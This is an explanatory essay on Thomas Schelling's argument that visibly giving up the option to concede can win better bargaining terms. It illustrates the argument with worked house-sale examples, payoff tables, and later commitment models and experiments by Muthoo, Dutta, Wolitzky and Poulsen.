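# The paradox that being unable to concede confers bargaining power

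## The argument that losing the option to concede wins better terms

Bargaining theory studies how parties divide a gain that they can have only if they agree, as when a buyer and a seller negotiate a price or two governments negotiate a border. Bargaining power is whatever lets one party get a larger share. Most of its proposed sources are unsurprising, such as money, patience, or a good offer from somebody else. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can also sometimes get better terms by visibly giving up the freedom to accept worse ones.

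An example from Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) helps define the terms needed to state the claim exactly. Aruna owns a house and would sell it for £50,000 or more. Mohan would buy it for £70,000 or less. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept rather than have no deal. The disagreement outcome is what each gets without a deal: Aruna keeps the house and Mohan keeps his money. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both prefer to the disagreement outcome, here every price between £50,000 and £70,000. A sale at any of these prices creates a total gain of £20,000, and the price determines how they split it. At £60,000 each gains £10,000, while at £52,000 Aruna gains £2,000 and Mohan gains £18,000.

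Schelling set aside the part of bargaining in which the parties look for changes that help both, as when an insurer saves money and pleases a client by paying cash instead of repairing the car. He focused on the part where more for one means less for the other. Suppose Aruna and Mohan each know both reservation prices. Mohan offers £52,000 and calls it final. Aruna has no reason to believe him, since she knows he would pay £60,000 rather than lose the house. But Mohan knows that she would take £52,000 rather than lose the sale, and she knows that he knows it. The same exchange can start from any price in the range, because at every price at least one of them would give more ground if the deal depended on it. In Schelling's words, "There is no resting place." They reach a deal when one of them concedes, believing the other will not.

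*Mysterious Bargaining* (Usher, 2008) treats this indeterminacy as the core of Schelling's essay and complains that readers tend to overlook it. Economists have since built models that give a definite answer, but Usher points out that they mostly do so by adding an assumption, either a shared sense of fairness or a fixed procedure for making offers. Muthoo's model is an example. If Aruna and Mohan lose equally from delay, he expects them to settle at about £60,000; if Mohan is the more impatient, he pays more. So the range may well have a natural settling point when delay hurts both sides. I think Schelling's argument survives this, because it needs only that the terms depend on what each side expects the other to hold out for, which a negotiator can change.

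### A house, a bet and a forfeit

Schelling's own example is also a house sale, in which the house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can announce that he will go no higher, but a seller who knows what the house is worth to him will discount the announcement. Schelling observed that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, so the buyer should look for a way to make his claim true. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, so that the house really is worth only $16,000 to him. This would convince the seller, but the buyer would be no better off paying $16,000 after the move than paying $20,000 before it.

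The other method is for the buyer to make an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. The bet changes nothing for him at $16,000 or less. At any higher price, the purchase leaves him a surplus of less than $4,000 and he forfeits $5,000, so he would be better off not buying. At $16,001, for example, he would lose $1,001. He would therefore refuse, and a seller who has seen the terms of the bet knows this.

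Schelling names no lowest price for the seller. Adding one to his example, say $15,000, brings the whole range into view.

| Price | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| $17,500 | $2,500 | −$2,500 | $2,500 |
| $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 | $4,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | −$5,000 | $5,000 |
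| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The bet cuts the top of the bargaining range from $20,000 to $16,000 and leaves the bottom at $15,000. The seller can now gain at most $1,000, compared with $2,500 from an even split without the bet, and the buyer gains at least $4,000. The sale creates $5,000 either way, so whatever the buyer gains by betting comes out of the seller's share. If the tactic works, the buyer never pays the forfeit, which serves only to rule out prices above $16,000.

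The bet is one kind of commitment, a step that removes or penalises a party's option to accept less than a stated demand. The forfeit is the concession cost, which is what a party loses, beyond the worse terms, by retreating from its demand. Schelling admitted that his bet was artificial (the seller might, for example, pay the third party to call it off), and he described more ordinary devices that have the same effect. The buyer may be an agent for a board of directors (his principal) that has authorised him to pay up to $16,000 (his mandate) and cannot meet again for several months. Or he may declare his figure so publicly that paying more would ruin his reputation as a bargainer. In every case he gives up flexibility, the freedom to accept any deal in the bargaining range once talks have begun.

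### The all-or-nothing version

On the first page of the essay, Schelling asks who backs up when two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. The drivers have no price to negotiate, and only one of them can get the road. Game theorists call this kind of conflict the game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

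The house sale becomes a game of chicken if each side has only two moves. The buyer can insist on $16,000 or give way, and the seller can insist on $19,000, the figure Schelling's seller shouts back, or give way. Suppose they settle on $17,500 if both give way. If both insist, there is no sale. Each cell lists the buyer's gain and then the seller's, still assuming the $15,000 minimum.

| | Seller insists | Seller gives way |
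|---|---|---|
| **Buyer insists** | $0, $0 | $4,000, $1,000 |
| **Buyer gives way** | $1,000, $4,000 | $2,500, $2,500 |

Each side does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If the seller is going to insist, the buyer should give way, since $1,000 is better than nothing. If the seller is going to give way, the buyer should insist. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only his own, and this game has three. In one the buyer insists and the seller gives way, in another the roles are reversed, and in the third each side chooses at random. In the random equilibrium each side insists 60% of the time, so 36% of sales fall through and each side gains $1,600 on average, compared with $2,500 if both gave way. In the Nobel Prize's background paper *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the prize committee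 describes a version in which two countries may each mobilise troops over a disputed territory, and considers the random equilibrium the more plausible one when the countries share no understanding of who should back off.

If the buyer binds himself before the seller moves, he removes the bottom row of the table. The seller then has to choose between $0 and $1,000, so the seller gives way and the buyer gets $4,000. Schelling wrote of a very similar two-move game, "Whoever can first commit himself wins."

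Schelling explained the mechanism with a legal doctrine, the "last clear chance", which recognises that before an accident there is a point at which one party can no longer prevent it but the other still can. If a driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other driver realises this, only the other driver can prevent a crash, so he has to yield. Binding oneself in a negotiation has the same effect. The other side is left with the last decision, and the commitment has already made agreeing its better option.

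### The six premises

Schelling did not lay his argument out as a list, but it rests on six premises, and each can fail separately.

1. A range of mutually acceptable deals exists. If the seller wanted $21,000 for a house worth $20,000 to the buyer, there would be nothing to divide and no use for a bet.

2. The bound party really cannot retreat, or would lose by retreating. A bet that the buyer can quietly cancel leaves him where he started. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, puts the general difficulty this way: a threat has value only for its influence on the other player's choice, so once that choice is a fact there is usually no reason to expect the threatener to want to go through with it.

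3. The other side knows this in time. A seller who never hears of the bet will hold out for $19,000 as before. Schelling called a commitment that the seller cannot see and understand "a needless surrender of flexibility".

4. The other side is still free to yield. If the seller has already bound himself to $19,000, the two have made incompatible commitments, which no single deal can satisfy. The same thing can happen by accident when the two bargain by letter.

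5. The other side follows its own payoffs rather than spite or a sense of fairness. At $16,000 the seller gets one fifth of the gain. He must prefer that to getting nothing, even though he has watched the buyer arrange it.

6. The demand lies within what the other side can accept. If the seller's true minimum were $16,500, the bet would kill a sale worth $3,500 to the two of them. That is an impasse, a failure to agree although a deal better for both sides existed.

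Given all six, the conclusion follows by working backwards from the last decision. The bound party will not improve its offer, so the other side can only accept the demand or take the disagreement outcome. The other side accepts because it is free to do so, acts on its own payoffs, and does better under the demand than under disagreement. The first party knows this, and it gains by binding itself as long as the demand gives it more than it could have expected from open haggling.

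If the second premise fails and the other side knows it, the buyer returns to ordinary haggling and has lost little. The buyer does worse when the second premise holds but a later one fails. The buyer is then stuck at $16,000 with a seller who has not heard about the commitment, cannot change position, is too angry to sell, or cannot go that low. The mistake is hard to undo because of whatever made the commitment convincing.

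### Why it looks like a paradox

An extra option does no harm to somebody choosing alone, because he can ignore it. A shopper facing a price tag loses nothing by having more money in his pocket. But an extra option can hurt a buyer who is bargaining, because the seller decides how hard to push by looking at what the buyer could be brought to pay. As Schelling put it, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". The buyer never wants to pay $19,000, but the seller's strategy depends on the buyer being able to.

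He also wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", though many weaknesses only hurt the bargainer. His illustrations include a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and who is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, and a government that receives foreign help because it cannot collect its own taxes. But in Muthoo's survey of the theory, the party that is more impatient or more afraid of risk gets the smaller share, and poverty hurts because it makes people impatient. A buyer who desperately needs the house has a high reservation price, which the seller can exploit. The buyer with the bet has in effect lowered his reservation price, and being unable to retreat helps him because $16,000 is a very good price for him.

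### Where the idea came from, and how much Schelling claimed for it

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 recollection, Schelling traced the idea to graduate school. He was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid the foundations of game theory, though not the book itself. Before he could develop the idea, he joined the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, and spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he repeatedly saw it confirmed. He wrote it up after moving to Yale in 1953. The economist Kenneth Boulding refereed the essay, and his enthusiasm encouraged Schelling to continue. The essay later became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

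Before Schelling's book, economists studying bargaining had mostly asked what a fair outcome would be, with John Nash as the main exception. Myerson gives the book much of the credit for changing that. He cites John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build modern game theory and wrote in 1988 that Schelling was the first to point out how much the ability or inability to make firm commitments matters. Schelling shared the 2005 Nobel economics prize with Robert Aumann, and the press release credited Schelling with showing that a party "can strengthen its position by overtly worsening its own options".

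Schelling's essay states this argument tentatively. He wrote that the power to constrain an adversary "may depend" on the power to bind oneself, and he closed the first part with five cautions, drawn from cases in which unions, the American government and diplomats had tied their own hands. A negotiator has to communicate a commitment persuasively as well as make it. Commitments are hard to establish, and neither party may be sure how strong one is. The other side may be able to commit itself too. Even then, the two sides seldom have equal opportunity to do so. A democratic government and a totalitarian one, for example, differ in how far they can bind themselves through public opinion. All such tactics also risk committing the negotiator to a demand the other side is unable to meet, which makes stalemate or breakdown likely.

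The cautions address the second, third, fourth and sixth premises but not the fifth. In the house example, Schelling granted in passing that an enraged seller might withhold the house "in sheer spite", but then went on as though sellers rarely do. He was more cautious about whether people can bind themselves. He thought that in a society where saying "cross my heart" was absolutely binding, bargaining theory would reduce to game strategy and the mechanics of communication. Since almost nobody lives in such a society, he considered the subject "mainly an empirical and institutional one", a matter of finding out who can commit, by what means, and how sure the other side can be of it.

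## How firmly a negotiator must be bound

The second premise, that the bound party cannot retreat or would lose by retreating, covers commitments that differ considerably in strength. A buyer might name $16,000 as his limit for the same house as before, which is worth $20,000 to him and $15,000 to the seller.

If the buyer is an agent whose board authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, he has no authority to offer more. Even if he thinks $17,500 is fair, his signature at that price would not bind the board, so the seller gains nothing by persuading him.

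After making the bet, the buyer can still pay more if he gives up the forfeit, so how firmly the bet binds him depends on the forfeit's size. The $5,000 rules out every higher price, as would anything above $4,000. With a forfeit of only $1,000, he would still come out ahead at any price below $19,000. The seller would then have good reason to keep pushing, because the bet would have lowered the top of the bargaining range by just $1,000.

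A buyer who merely says that he will go no higher has not changed his payoffs. Schelling found this case hard to classify. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer would pay $20,000, the buyer declares himself firmly resolved to stop at $16,000, and the seller gives in. The buyer may have meant it because he was confident that the seller would yield, and then it is not obvious that anybody was fooled. But if his resolve depends on that confidence, he has no reason to keep it once the seller refuses. His announcement binds him only if going back on it would harm him, for example by damaging his reputation.

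### Commitment and the things that resemble it

Other advantages can also get the buyer a low price and are easy to confuse with commitment. They differ in which payoffs they change. The figures below compare them at the even-split price of $17,500 and if there is no sale.

| What the buyer has done | His gain at $17,500 | His gain if no sale | Seller's gain if no sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |
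| Given up the authority to pay over $16,000 | Not available | $0 | $0 |
| Bet $5,000 that he will not pay over $16,000 | −$2,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Announced a limit of $16,000 | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Pretended that the house is worth only $16,000 to him | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Found an identical house for $16,000 | $2,500 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Become more patient | $2,500, and he loses less of it by waiting | $0 | $0 |
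| Threatened harm that would cost him $1,000 and the seller $3,000 | $2,500 | −$1,000 if he does it | −$3,000 if he does it |

A buyer who has found an identical house for $16,000 is most like the buyer with the bet, because he too will refuse to pay more than that. If the talks fail, however, he buys the other house and gains $4,000, while the buyer with the bet gains nothing. An outside offer is therefore better to have than a bet, but it helps only if it beats the deal the negotiator already expects. In an example from Muthoo's survey, Aruna expects to sell her house to Mohan for £60,000. A rival's fixed offer of £59,000 doesn't raise the price, because Mohan knows that she would rather have his £60,000. If the rival offers £62,000, Mohan has to match it.

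A patient buyer will usually pay less too, but he would still rather pay $17,500 than lose the house, and the seller may know this.

A bluff changes only what the seller believes. Schelling contrasted the ordinary bargainer, who asserts a reservation price, with the one who can bind himself and so "proceeds to make his". A bluffing buyer therefore loses if the seller finds out his true position, while a committed buyer needs the seller to know it.

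A threat to do harm lowers the seller's disagreement outcome. Suppose the buyer owns the plot next door and threatens to build an ugly shed, which would cost him $1,000 and take $3,000 off the value of the seller's house. A seller who believed this would accept as little as $12,000. But once the talks have failed, the buyer would rather save his $1,000, so he needs some commitment to make the threat believable. Muthoo illustrates the problem with a policeman who catches a thief holding a stolen million dollars and bargains over a bribe. Muthoo expects the bribe to be half a million however severe the legal penalty, because the policeman gets nothing by reporting the thief and both of them know it. A policeman who bound himself to report anybody who paid less than $900,000 would presumably do better.

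### Paying the third party to call off the bet

Schelling conceded that the seller in his example could pay the third party to cancel the bet, and this is a serious weakness. The buyer won't pay more than $16,000 while the bet stands, so the bet is worth almost nothing to the third party, who should be willing to give it up for a small sum. The seller can offer him $100 for a release and say that he will otherwise sell the house for $16,000. The third party has to believe this, since it is what the seller would do. Once the bet is cancelled, haggling resumes over the whole range from $15,000 to $20,000. If the buyer and seller settle on $17,500, the seller gains $2,400 after paying for the release, compared with $1,000 if he had accepted the buyer's demand.

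Schelling called the forfeit a "transfer cost" rather than a "real cost" because it would move $5,000 from the buyer to the third party without destroying anything. If all three negotiate together, they still have $5,000 to divide, and the bet doesn't determine how. A contractual penalty of this kind mostly changes whom the seller has to negotiate with. The buyer hopes the third party will be harder to reach than he is, or less willing to give way.

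Any expense in reaching the third party binds the buyer, up to that amount. In this example a release is worth $1,500 to the seller, the difference between gaining $1,000 and gaining $2,500. If finding the third party and travelling to him would cost $1,600, the seller will not seek a release and the bet holds. Schelling suggested betting with a number of people, so that the cost of bringing them all into the negotiation would be too high.

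The other remedy is a third party with its own reasons to refuse. Schelling describes it in a footnote about two firms that can trade only with each other. One firm sells an outsider the right to a royalty on its output for a lump sum. It sets the royalty so high that it would lose money on any deal except the one that would have given it the whole joint profit without the royalty. The other firm sees the contract and settles for its minimum, and the firm that sold the royalty keeps its gain as the lump sum. But the losing firm can threaten the royalty holder that it will make no deal, leaving the royalty worthless, unless he gives it up. Schelling imagined institutions that would specialise in buying such royalties and whose success would depend on "a reputation for never renegotiating". Releasing one client would damage the rest of their business, so the losing firm would have nothing to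 tempt them with.

The buyer's inability to concede then depends on what the institution would lose by releasing him, so the seller has to judge how firmly the institution is bound as well as read the contract. A friend who took the bet over dinner would probably let the buyer off, but a company that sold such bets to thousands of buyers would not, even if the seller turned out to be unable to go below $16,500 and the buyer was begging for a release.

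### Reinterpreting the commitment

A commitment can also fail because of its wording. Suppose the buyer has bet that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house. The seller can offer him the house for $16,000 and the curtains for $1,500. The buyer could accept without losing the bet, so the seller can hold out for the extra $1,500, and the bet no longer protects the buyer. Schelling made the same point about wages. If the parties can replace part of a wage demand with fringe benefits that cannot be converted into a wage, the side that committed itself to a figure has an "out", which weakens its commitment.

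Schelling observed that a concession brings the terms closer to what the opponent wants and also lowers the opponent's estimate of how firm the conceding party is, possibly to the point where he believes none of its later commitments. A party that has overreached and must retreat therefore needs an excuse, preferably a reading of its original position under which it has not retreated at all. An opponent who wants the concession should help find that excuse and should not treat the retreat as evidence about the other's firmness, because otherwise the concession may never come.

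A negotiator can also loosen an opponent's commitment when the opponent wants to keep it. If a union has committed itself to a wage that follows "productivity", management can argue that the word has several meanings until the members can no longer tell whether their leaders have kept the promise. A principle is easier to reinterpret than a number, but Schelling thought that a convincing commitment usually has to rest on a principle, because nobody will believe that a union is immovable at $2.07½ an hour when it could equally well have chosen $2.02¼.

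*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) describes the negotiations between Canada and the United States from 1985 to 1988 over the waters of the Canadian Arctic archipelago. Canada had publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters, and once Canadians saw the talks as a challenge to that sovereignty, their government had little room to compromise. In a later round the negotiators avoided the question of sovereignty, and this constraint no longer applied. Dutta regards this as effectively a climbdown. The public evidently cared more about the principle of sovereignty than about the outcome of the talks.

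### Muthoo's model: a price on every step back

Most real commitments fall somewhere between an absolute bar on conceding and an empty announcement. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, treats firmness as a matter of degree. Two parties, A and B, divide a gain of size 1 and simultaneously state the share they want. Either can later accept less, but at a cost. In the simplest case, the cost is a fixed amount for each unit of retreat, kA for A and kB for B. If A demands 0.8 and accepts 0.7, it ends up with 0.7 − 0.1 × kA.

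When the demands clash, Muthoo assumes that the two sides end at the Nash bargaining solution, without modeling the haggling itself. This solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the deal that maximizes the product of A's gain and B's gain, each measured from the disagreement outcome. The gains are calculated after subtracting any concession costs, so each side can influence the final deal through the demand it states beforehand.

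Suppose that the two demands just fit together, with A asking for a share a and B for the remaining 1 − a. If A now asks for slightly more, somebody has to retreat. Because the Nash solution maximises a product, the retreat falls on the side that loses the smaller proportion of its gain. When A gives up a small amount, it loses that amount multiplied by 1 + kA, which as a proportion of its gain is (1 + kA)/a for each unit. The figure for B is (1 + kB)/(1 − a). If A's figure is the larger, B will be the one to retreat, so A should have asked for more. If B's is the larger, B should have asked for more. Neither side wants to change its demand only when the two figures are equal:

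(1 + kA)/a = (1 + kB)/(1 − a)

Solving for a gives A's share:

a = (1 + kA)/(2 + kA + kB)

This fits Muthoo's general 1996 result that, under certain assumptions about the costs of revoking a demand, there is exactly one equilibrium, and a bargainer's share in it strictly increases with her marginal cost of revoking.

If kA and kB are both zero, A gets half the gain, and demands that can be withdrawn without penalty have no effect on the outcome. If kA is 3 and kB is 0, A gets four fifths. In the house sale, where the gain to divide is $5,000, that gives the buyer $4,000 and sets the price at $16,000. A buyer who would owe $3 for every dollar he went above his stated limit therefore gets the same price as the buyer who bet $5,000.

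The buyer gets the $16,000 price even though he has not ruled out paying more. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and forfeit $3,000, so he would accept any price below that rather than lose the house. Stating a limit of $16,000 has therefore lowered his reservation price from $20,000 to $17,000. In this example the Nash solution is halfway between the two reservation prices, unless that is below the buyer's stated limit, so the price drops from $17,500 to $16,000. A higher concession cost helps him because it makes each further dollar more painful and he will walk away sooner.

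The buyer also has to choose the right limit. In the next figures, his concession cost is still $3 per dollar, and the seller asks for $19,000 and can lower the price at no cost.

| Buyer's stated limit | Agreed price | Forfeit paid | Buyer's gain after the forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | $17,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| $15,600 | $15,850 | $750 | $3,400 |
| $15,000 | $15,625 | $1,875 | $2,500 |

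A limit below $16,000 brings the price down further, but the buyer cannot hold to it, and he forfeits more than he saves. At a limit of $15,000 he is no better off than if he had never committed himself. In his survey, Muthoo uses Schelling's example of a union that insists on $2 an hour, and writes that the tactic raises bargaining power only if the cost of backing down is large enough. In the 1996 model, though, even a small concession cost appears to help, as long as the demand is small enough to match. With kA at 1 and kB at 0, A can hold out for two thirds.

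The advantage depends on how firmly each party is bound relative to the other. If the seller also loses $3 for every dollar he retreats, the price returns to $17,500, as it does whenever the two costs are equal. The parties lose no sales by binding themselves in this model, because Muthoo assumes the Nash solution, which always picks a deal. In a 1982 model by the economist Vincent Crawford, the parties do not yet know what retreating will cost them when they state their demands, and the talks can break down.

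### Dutta's model: the other side needs room to retreat

Rohan Dutta, an economist at McGill University, replaced the Nash solution with a decision for each side. He first studied a single round of bargaining, in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012). Both sides state their demands simultaneously. If the demands clash, each side decides, again simultaneously, whether to stick to its own or back down and accept what the other's demand leaves it. A side that backs down incurs a concession cost that grows with the gap between the demands. If both stick, they get nothing.

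Suppose that in the house sale each side loses $1 for every dollar it retreats, and that the seller asks for $19,500. If the buyer offers $16,000, the gap is $3,500, and either side would pay a penalty of that size for accepting the other's price. The buyer would gain only $500 on the house and the seller only $1,000, so neither backs down and there is no sale. If the buyer offers $18,000 instead, the penalty falls to $1,500. That is still more than the buyer's $500 gain, so he won't back down. But the seller would gain $3,000 by selling at $18,000, which more than covers the penalty, so he accepts.

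The seller's extreme demand allowed the buyer to do better with a milder one. Asking for $19,500 left the buyer so little to gain from conceding that even a modest concession cost kept him from doing so. The more extreme a demand is, the more it strengthens the opponent's commitment. In Dutta's model, a demand can therefore be too extreme well before it reaches the other side's reservation price, which is the limit usually read into Schelling's warning about demands that go beyond the other side's ability to concede.

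For the same reason, no concession cost of this kind, however high, will get a bargainer the whole gain. If the buyer in the house sale demands a price of $15,000, the seller can ask for $15,100. The seller will hold out, since backing down would give him nothing and cost him $100. Even a buyer who loses $3 for every dollar he concedes will agree, because agreeing takes only $400 from his gain of $5,000. An opponent can exploit a cost that rises with the size of the retreat, because small retreats are cheap. A flat forfeit such as Schelling's $5,000 prevents this because the full amount is due as soon as the bargainer concedes a dollar.

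In equilibrium neither side backs down, because a side that expected to do so would have asked for less and avoided the concession cost. With one round and costs proportional to the retreat, the two demands add up to exactly the amount being divided, and B's share divided by A's lies between kB/(1 + kA) and (1 + kB)/kA. This allows a range of splits, whereas Muthoo's model gives only one.

| kA | kB | A's share in Muthoo's model | A's share in Dutta's model |
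|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | 47% to 53% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 60% to 80% |
| 30 | 10 | 74% | 73% to 76% |

When A's concession cost rises, both ends of A's range move up, which also supports Schelling's claim. When both costs rise together, the range narrows towards a single split that depends on their ratio. If kA is three times kB, that split gives A 75%.

In the later model, if both sides stick to their demands, a new round begins in which each can make any demand it likes. Dutta assumes that making a lower demand in a new round carries no penalty because, he argues, a political audience, for example, pays more attention to an open concession during talks than to a softer position months later. This is a strong assumption, and he notes that other economists have assumed the opposite. How much each side loses by waiting depends on its discount factor, the fraction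 of a gain's value that remains if it comes one round later.

He pays special attention to negotiators who know each other well. He assumes that they will not follow a plan if both prefer another plan that they would follow at some other point in the same talks. Game theorists call this renegotiation-proofness. After any failed round, they face the same situation as at the start, with the same gain to divide, the same costs and the same freedom to make new demands. So if they would agree on a price of $17,000 in the third round, they could agree on it in the first, and both would save the cost of waiting. Under this assumption, they always settle at once.

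Strangers may fail to coordinate in this way, and Dutta finds that agreement can then be delayed, though only up to a limit. A round ends without agreement only if both demands are so extreme that neither side would accept the other's, and that neither could get the other to back down by trimming its own demand a little. The further away the eventual agreement is, the more extreme the demands have to be. Such talks therefore begin with very high demands that soften as the deal approaches, as is common in real bargaining.

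### How firmness compares with patience and with the stakes

In the repeated version patience and concession costs are separate sources of bargaining power, and each can make up for a lack of the other. When both sides find retreat very costly and they settle at once, Dutta shows that A's gain divided by B's approaches

γ × (1 − δB)/(1 − δA)

where γ is A's concession cost divided by B's, and δA and δB are the discount factors. Suppose a dollar in the next round is worth 95 cents to A and 90 cents to B. Then (1 − δB)/(1 − δA) is 0.10/0.05, or 2. With equal concession costs A gets two thirds. B can get back to an even split only by making its own concession cost twice as high as A's.

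This limit is an example of the Kalai bargaining solution, which the economist Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977. It keeps the two parties' gains in a fixed ratio and makes both gains as large as that ratio allows. Dutta contrasts this with earlier work on commitment, including Muthoo's, which supports versions of the Nash solution. In the house sale, where both sides count their gains in dollars, the two models give the same split if the parties are equally patient and backing down is very costly for both. They can differ when something is worth more to one side than to the other.

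Dutta borrows an example from Kalai in which two players with equal patience and equal concession costs divide 100 chips. If each player can exchange a chip for $1, the Nash and Kalai solutions both give them 50 chips each. If player 1 can instead exchange each chip for $3, the Nash solution still gives them 50 each, because tripling one player's gains triples the product of their gains for every division, so the same division still maximizes it. The Kalai solution gives 25 chips to player 1 and 75 to player 2, so that each ends up with $75.

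Player 1 therefore gets more money than before but fewer chips. This happens because the concession cost in Dutta's model depends on how many chips a player gives up, not on what they are worth to him. Dutta is thinking of cases such as a politician whose voters punish her for retreating, however much she cares about the agreement. The same cost deters a player less when every chip is worth $3 to him, because he loses more if the deal fails. A forfeit that would stop a mildly interested buyer from raising his offer may therefore not stop one who badly wants the house.

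### How long the binding has to last

A commitment that cannot be broken while it lasts may still give little bargaining power if it soon expires. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, studied bargainers who take turns making offers. Before each round, both can commit to refuse any share below a level they choose. They cannot break the commitment during the round, but it lapses when the round ends. Negotiators who receive new instructions from their principals after every failed meeting might be in this position. Committing slightly reduces a bargainer's payoff, and the reduction grows with the share the bargainer insists on.

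The party making the offer in a round has no reason to bear the cost of committing itself, because it can propose the terms it wants. The party receiving the offer commits itself to the largest share that the other would give up rather than wait for the next round. The two agree immediately, and the party that moves second does better, whereas the first mover does better in the standard model without commitments.

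The gain is small, though, because the seller needs to wait only one round for the buyer's commitment to expire. Suppose the seller makes the offer, the parties would split the $5,000 evenly if this round failed, and a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents to each of them today. The seller can expect $2,500 next round, which is worth $2,250 to him now, so the buyer can insist on the remaining $2,750. The price is then $17,250, only $250 below the even split.

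## What the other side must know, and when

The third premise is that a commitment, however firm, can change the other side's decision only if the other side knows about it in time. If the buyer makes his bet and tells nobody, the seller still expects about $17,500 and holds out for it, and the sale falls through. If the seller does give way at $16,000, he would have done so for any buyer who held out as long. A hidden bet therefore never improves the price and sometimes loses the buyer the house, which is why Schelling warned that the surrender would be "needless".

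The buyer can repair the mistake by showing the seller the bet, provided the seller has not yet sold to somebody else or committed himself to a higher price. A signed bet is easy to show, but a buyer who stakes his reputation on a limit needs an audience that will hear both the limit and the final price. If either stays secret, he could pay more without losing his reputation, and the seller knows it. Schelling noted that a party without an audience may try to keep the other side's audience out of the talks, and that two parties who both fear a stalemate may agree to keep the talks secret.

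### The advantage of being out of reach

In Schelling's example of bargaining by letter, a promise binds as soon as it is signed, so the buyer and seller can commit to incompatible prices before either receives the other's letter. Suppose the buyer knows that the seller is at sea for a month and can send letters but not receive them. If the buyer signs a commitment to pay no more than $16,000, the seller will not hear of it and may well sign one to accept no less than $19,000. The buyer's commitment cannot deter the seller, so the buyer has good reason not to make it. The seller can commit freely because he cannot receive news that would deter him.

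The advantage depends on the buyer knowing that the seller is out of reach. Schelling thought a bargainer could gain a similar advantage from not knowing the other side's customs. A foreigner who doesn't recognise the ceremony by which the locals bind themselves will not be deterred by it. If the locals realise this, they know that only their own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives a formula for how large this advantage can be. Two parties take turns making offers, and each offer has some chance of getting lost, in which case the talks move to the next round. Suppose the buyer goes first, all of his offers arrive, and a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. For the $5,000 gain from the house sale, the formula gives these prices.

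| Chance that each of the seller's offers gets lost | Buyer's share of the gain | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | $17,368 |
| 25% | 64% | $16,776 |
| 50% | 76% | $16,184 |
| 100% | 100% | $15,000 |

The seller accepts the buyer's first offer in every row, so he never makes an offer that could get lost. He accepts because he knows that if he refused, his own offer might not get through and he would have waited for nothing. When the chance of loss is 100%, he can only accept or refuse the buyer's offers.

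### An experiment in choosing not to look

A negotiator who can be reached might get the same advantage by refusing to listen. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, tested whether people see this, with 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 15 rounds, players A and B divided 100 points, worth about $3.60. Participants kept the same role throughout but met a random partner each round. A demanded a number of points, and then B did. If the demands totaled 100 or less, each player got their demand. Otherwise, neither got anything.

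If B sees that A has demanded 90, B must either ask for 10 or less or leave both players with nothing. A can exploit this by asking for nearly everything. But if A knows that B will not see the demand, A cannot count on B to ask for only what is left. Any two demands that add up to 100 are then in equilibrium, though Poulsen predicted that the players would settle on half each, and that B would therefore gain by not looking.

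He ran four versions of the game. In the first, B always saw A's demand. In the second, B decided whether to look, and A learned of this decision before making a demand. The third was the same except that A did not learn what B had decided. In the fourth, B decided whether to look only after A had made the demand. The averages over all rounds were as follows.

| Version | B's decision | A's demand | A's earnings | B's earnings |
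|---|---|---|---|---|
| B always looks | – | 60.2 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| A knows B's decision | Not to look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| A knows B's decision | To look | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| A does not know B's decision | Not to look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| A does not know B's decision | To look | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| B decides after A's demand | Not to look | 59.5 | 28.3 | 25.9 |
| B decides after A's demand | To look | 59.5 | 46.3 | 34.6 |

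Refusing to look gained B about 15 points when A knew of it and lost B about 12 points when A did not. When A did not know, A had no reason to demand less, and the two demands often clashed. This is good evidence for Schelling's warning, because B gave up the same freedom in both cases and only A's knowledge differed.

The B players took a long time to learn this. At first, more than 60% of them chose to look when A knew their decision. That share fell steadily and was under 15% by the end. When B decided after A's demand, looking was the better choice, and between 80% and 95% looked throughout. Poulsen infers that people start out believing that information is always good and have to unlearn it. Someone selling a house or a company will seldom get 15 attempts to do so.

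The commitment in this experiment was also unusually mild, because it only raised B's share from about a third of the points to half, which A could hardly resent. When B had visibly refused to look, A demanded more than 50 points in only 5 of 382 cases, and the players reached agreement 93% of the time, compared with 76% when B had chosen to look. A earned almost the same on average either way, because B often rejected the larger demands A made after learning that B would look. A buyer who uses a bet to take four fifths of the gain from a sale is asking for much more than half.

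### When the other side sees the demand only roughly

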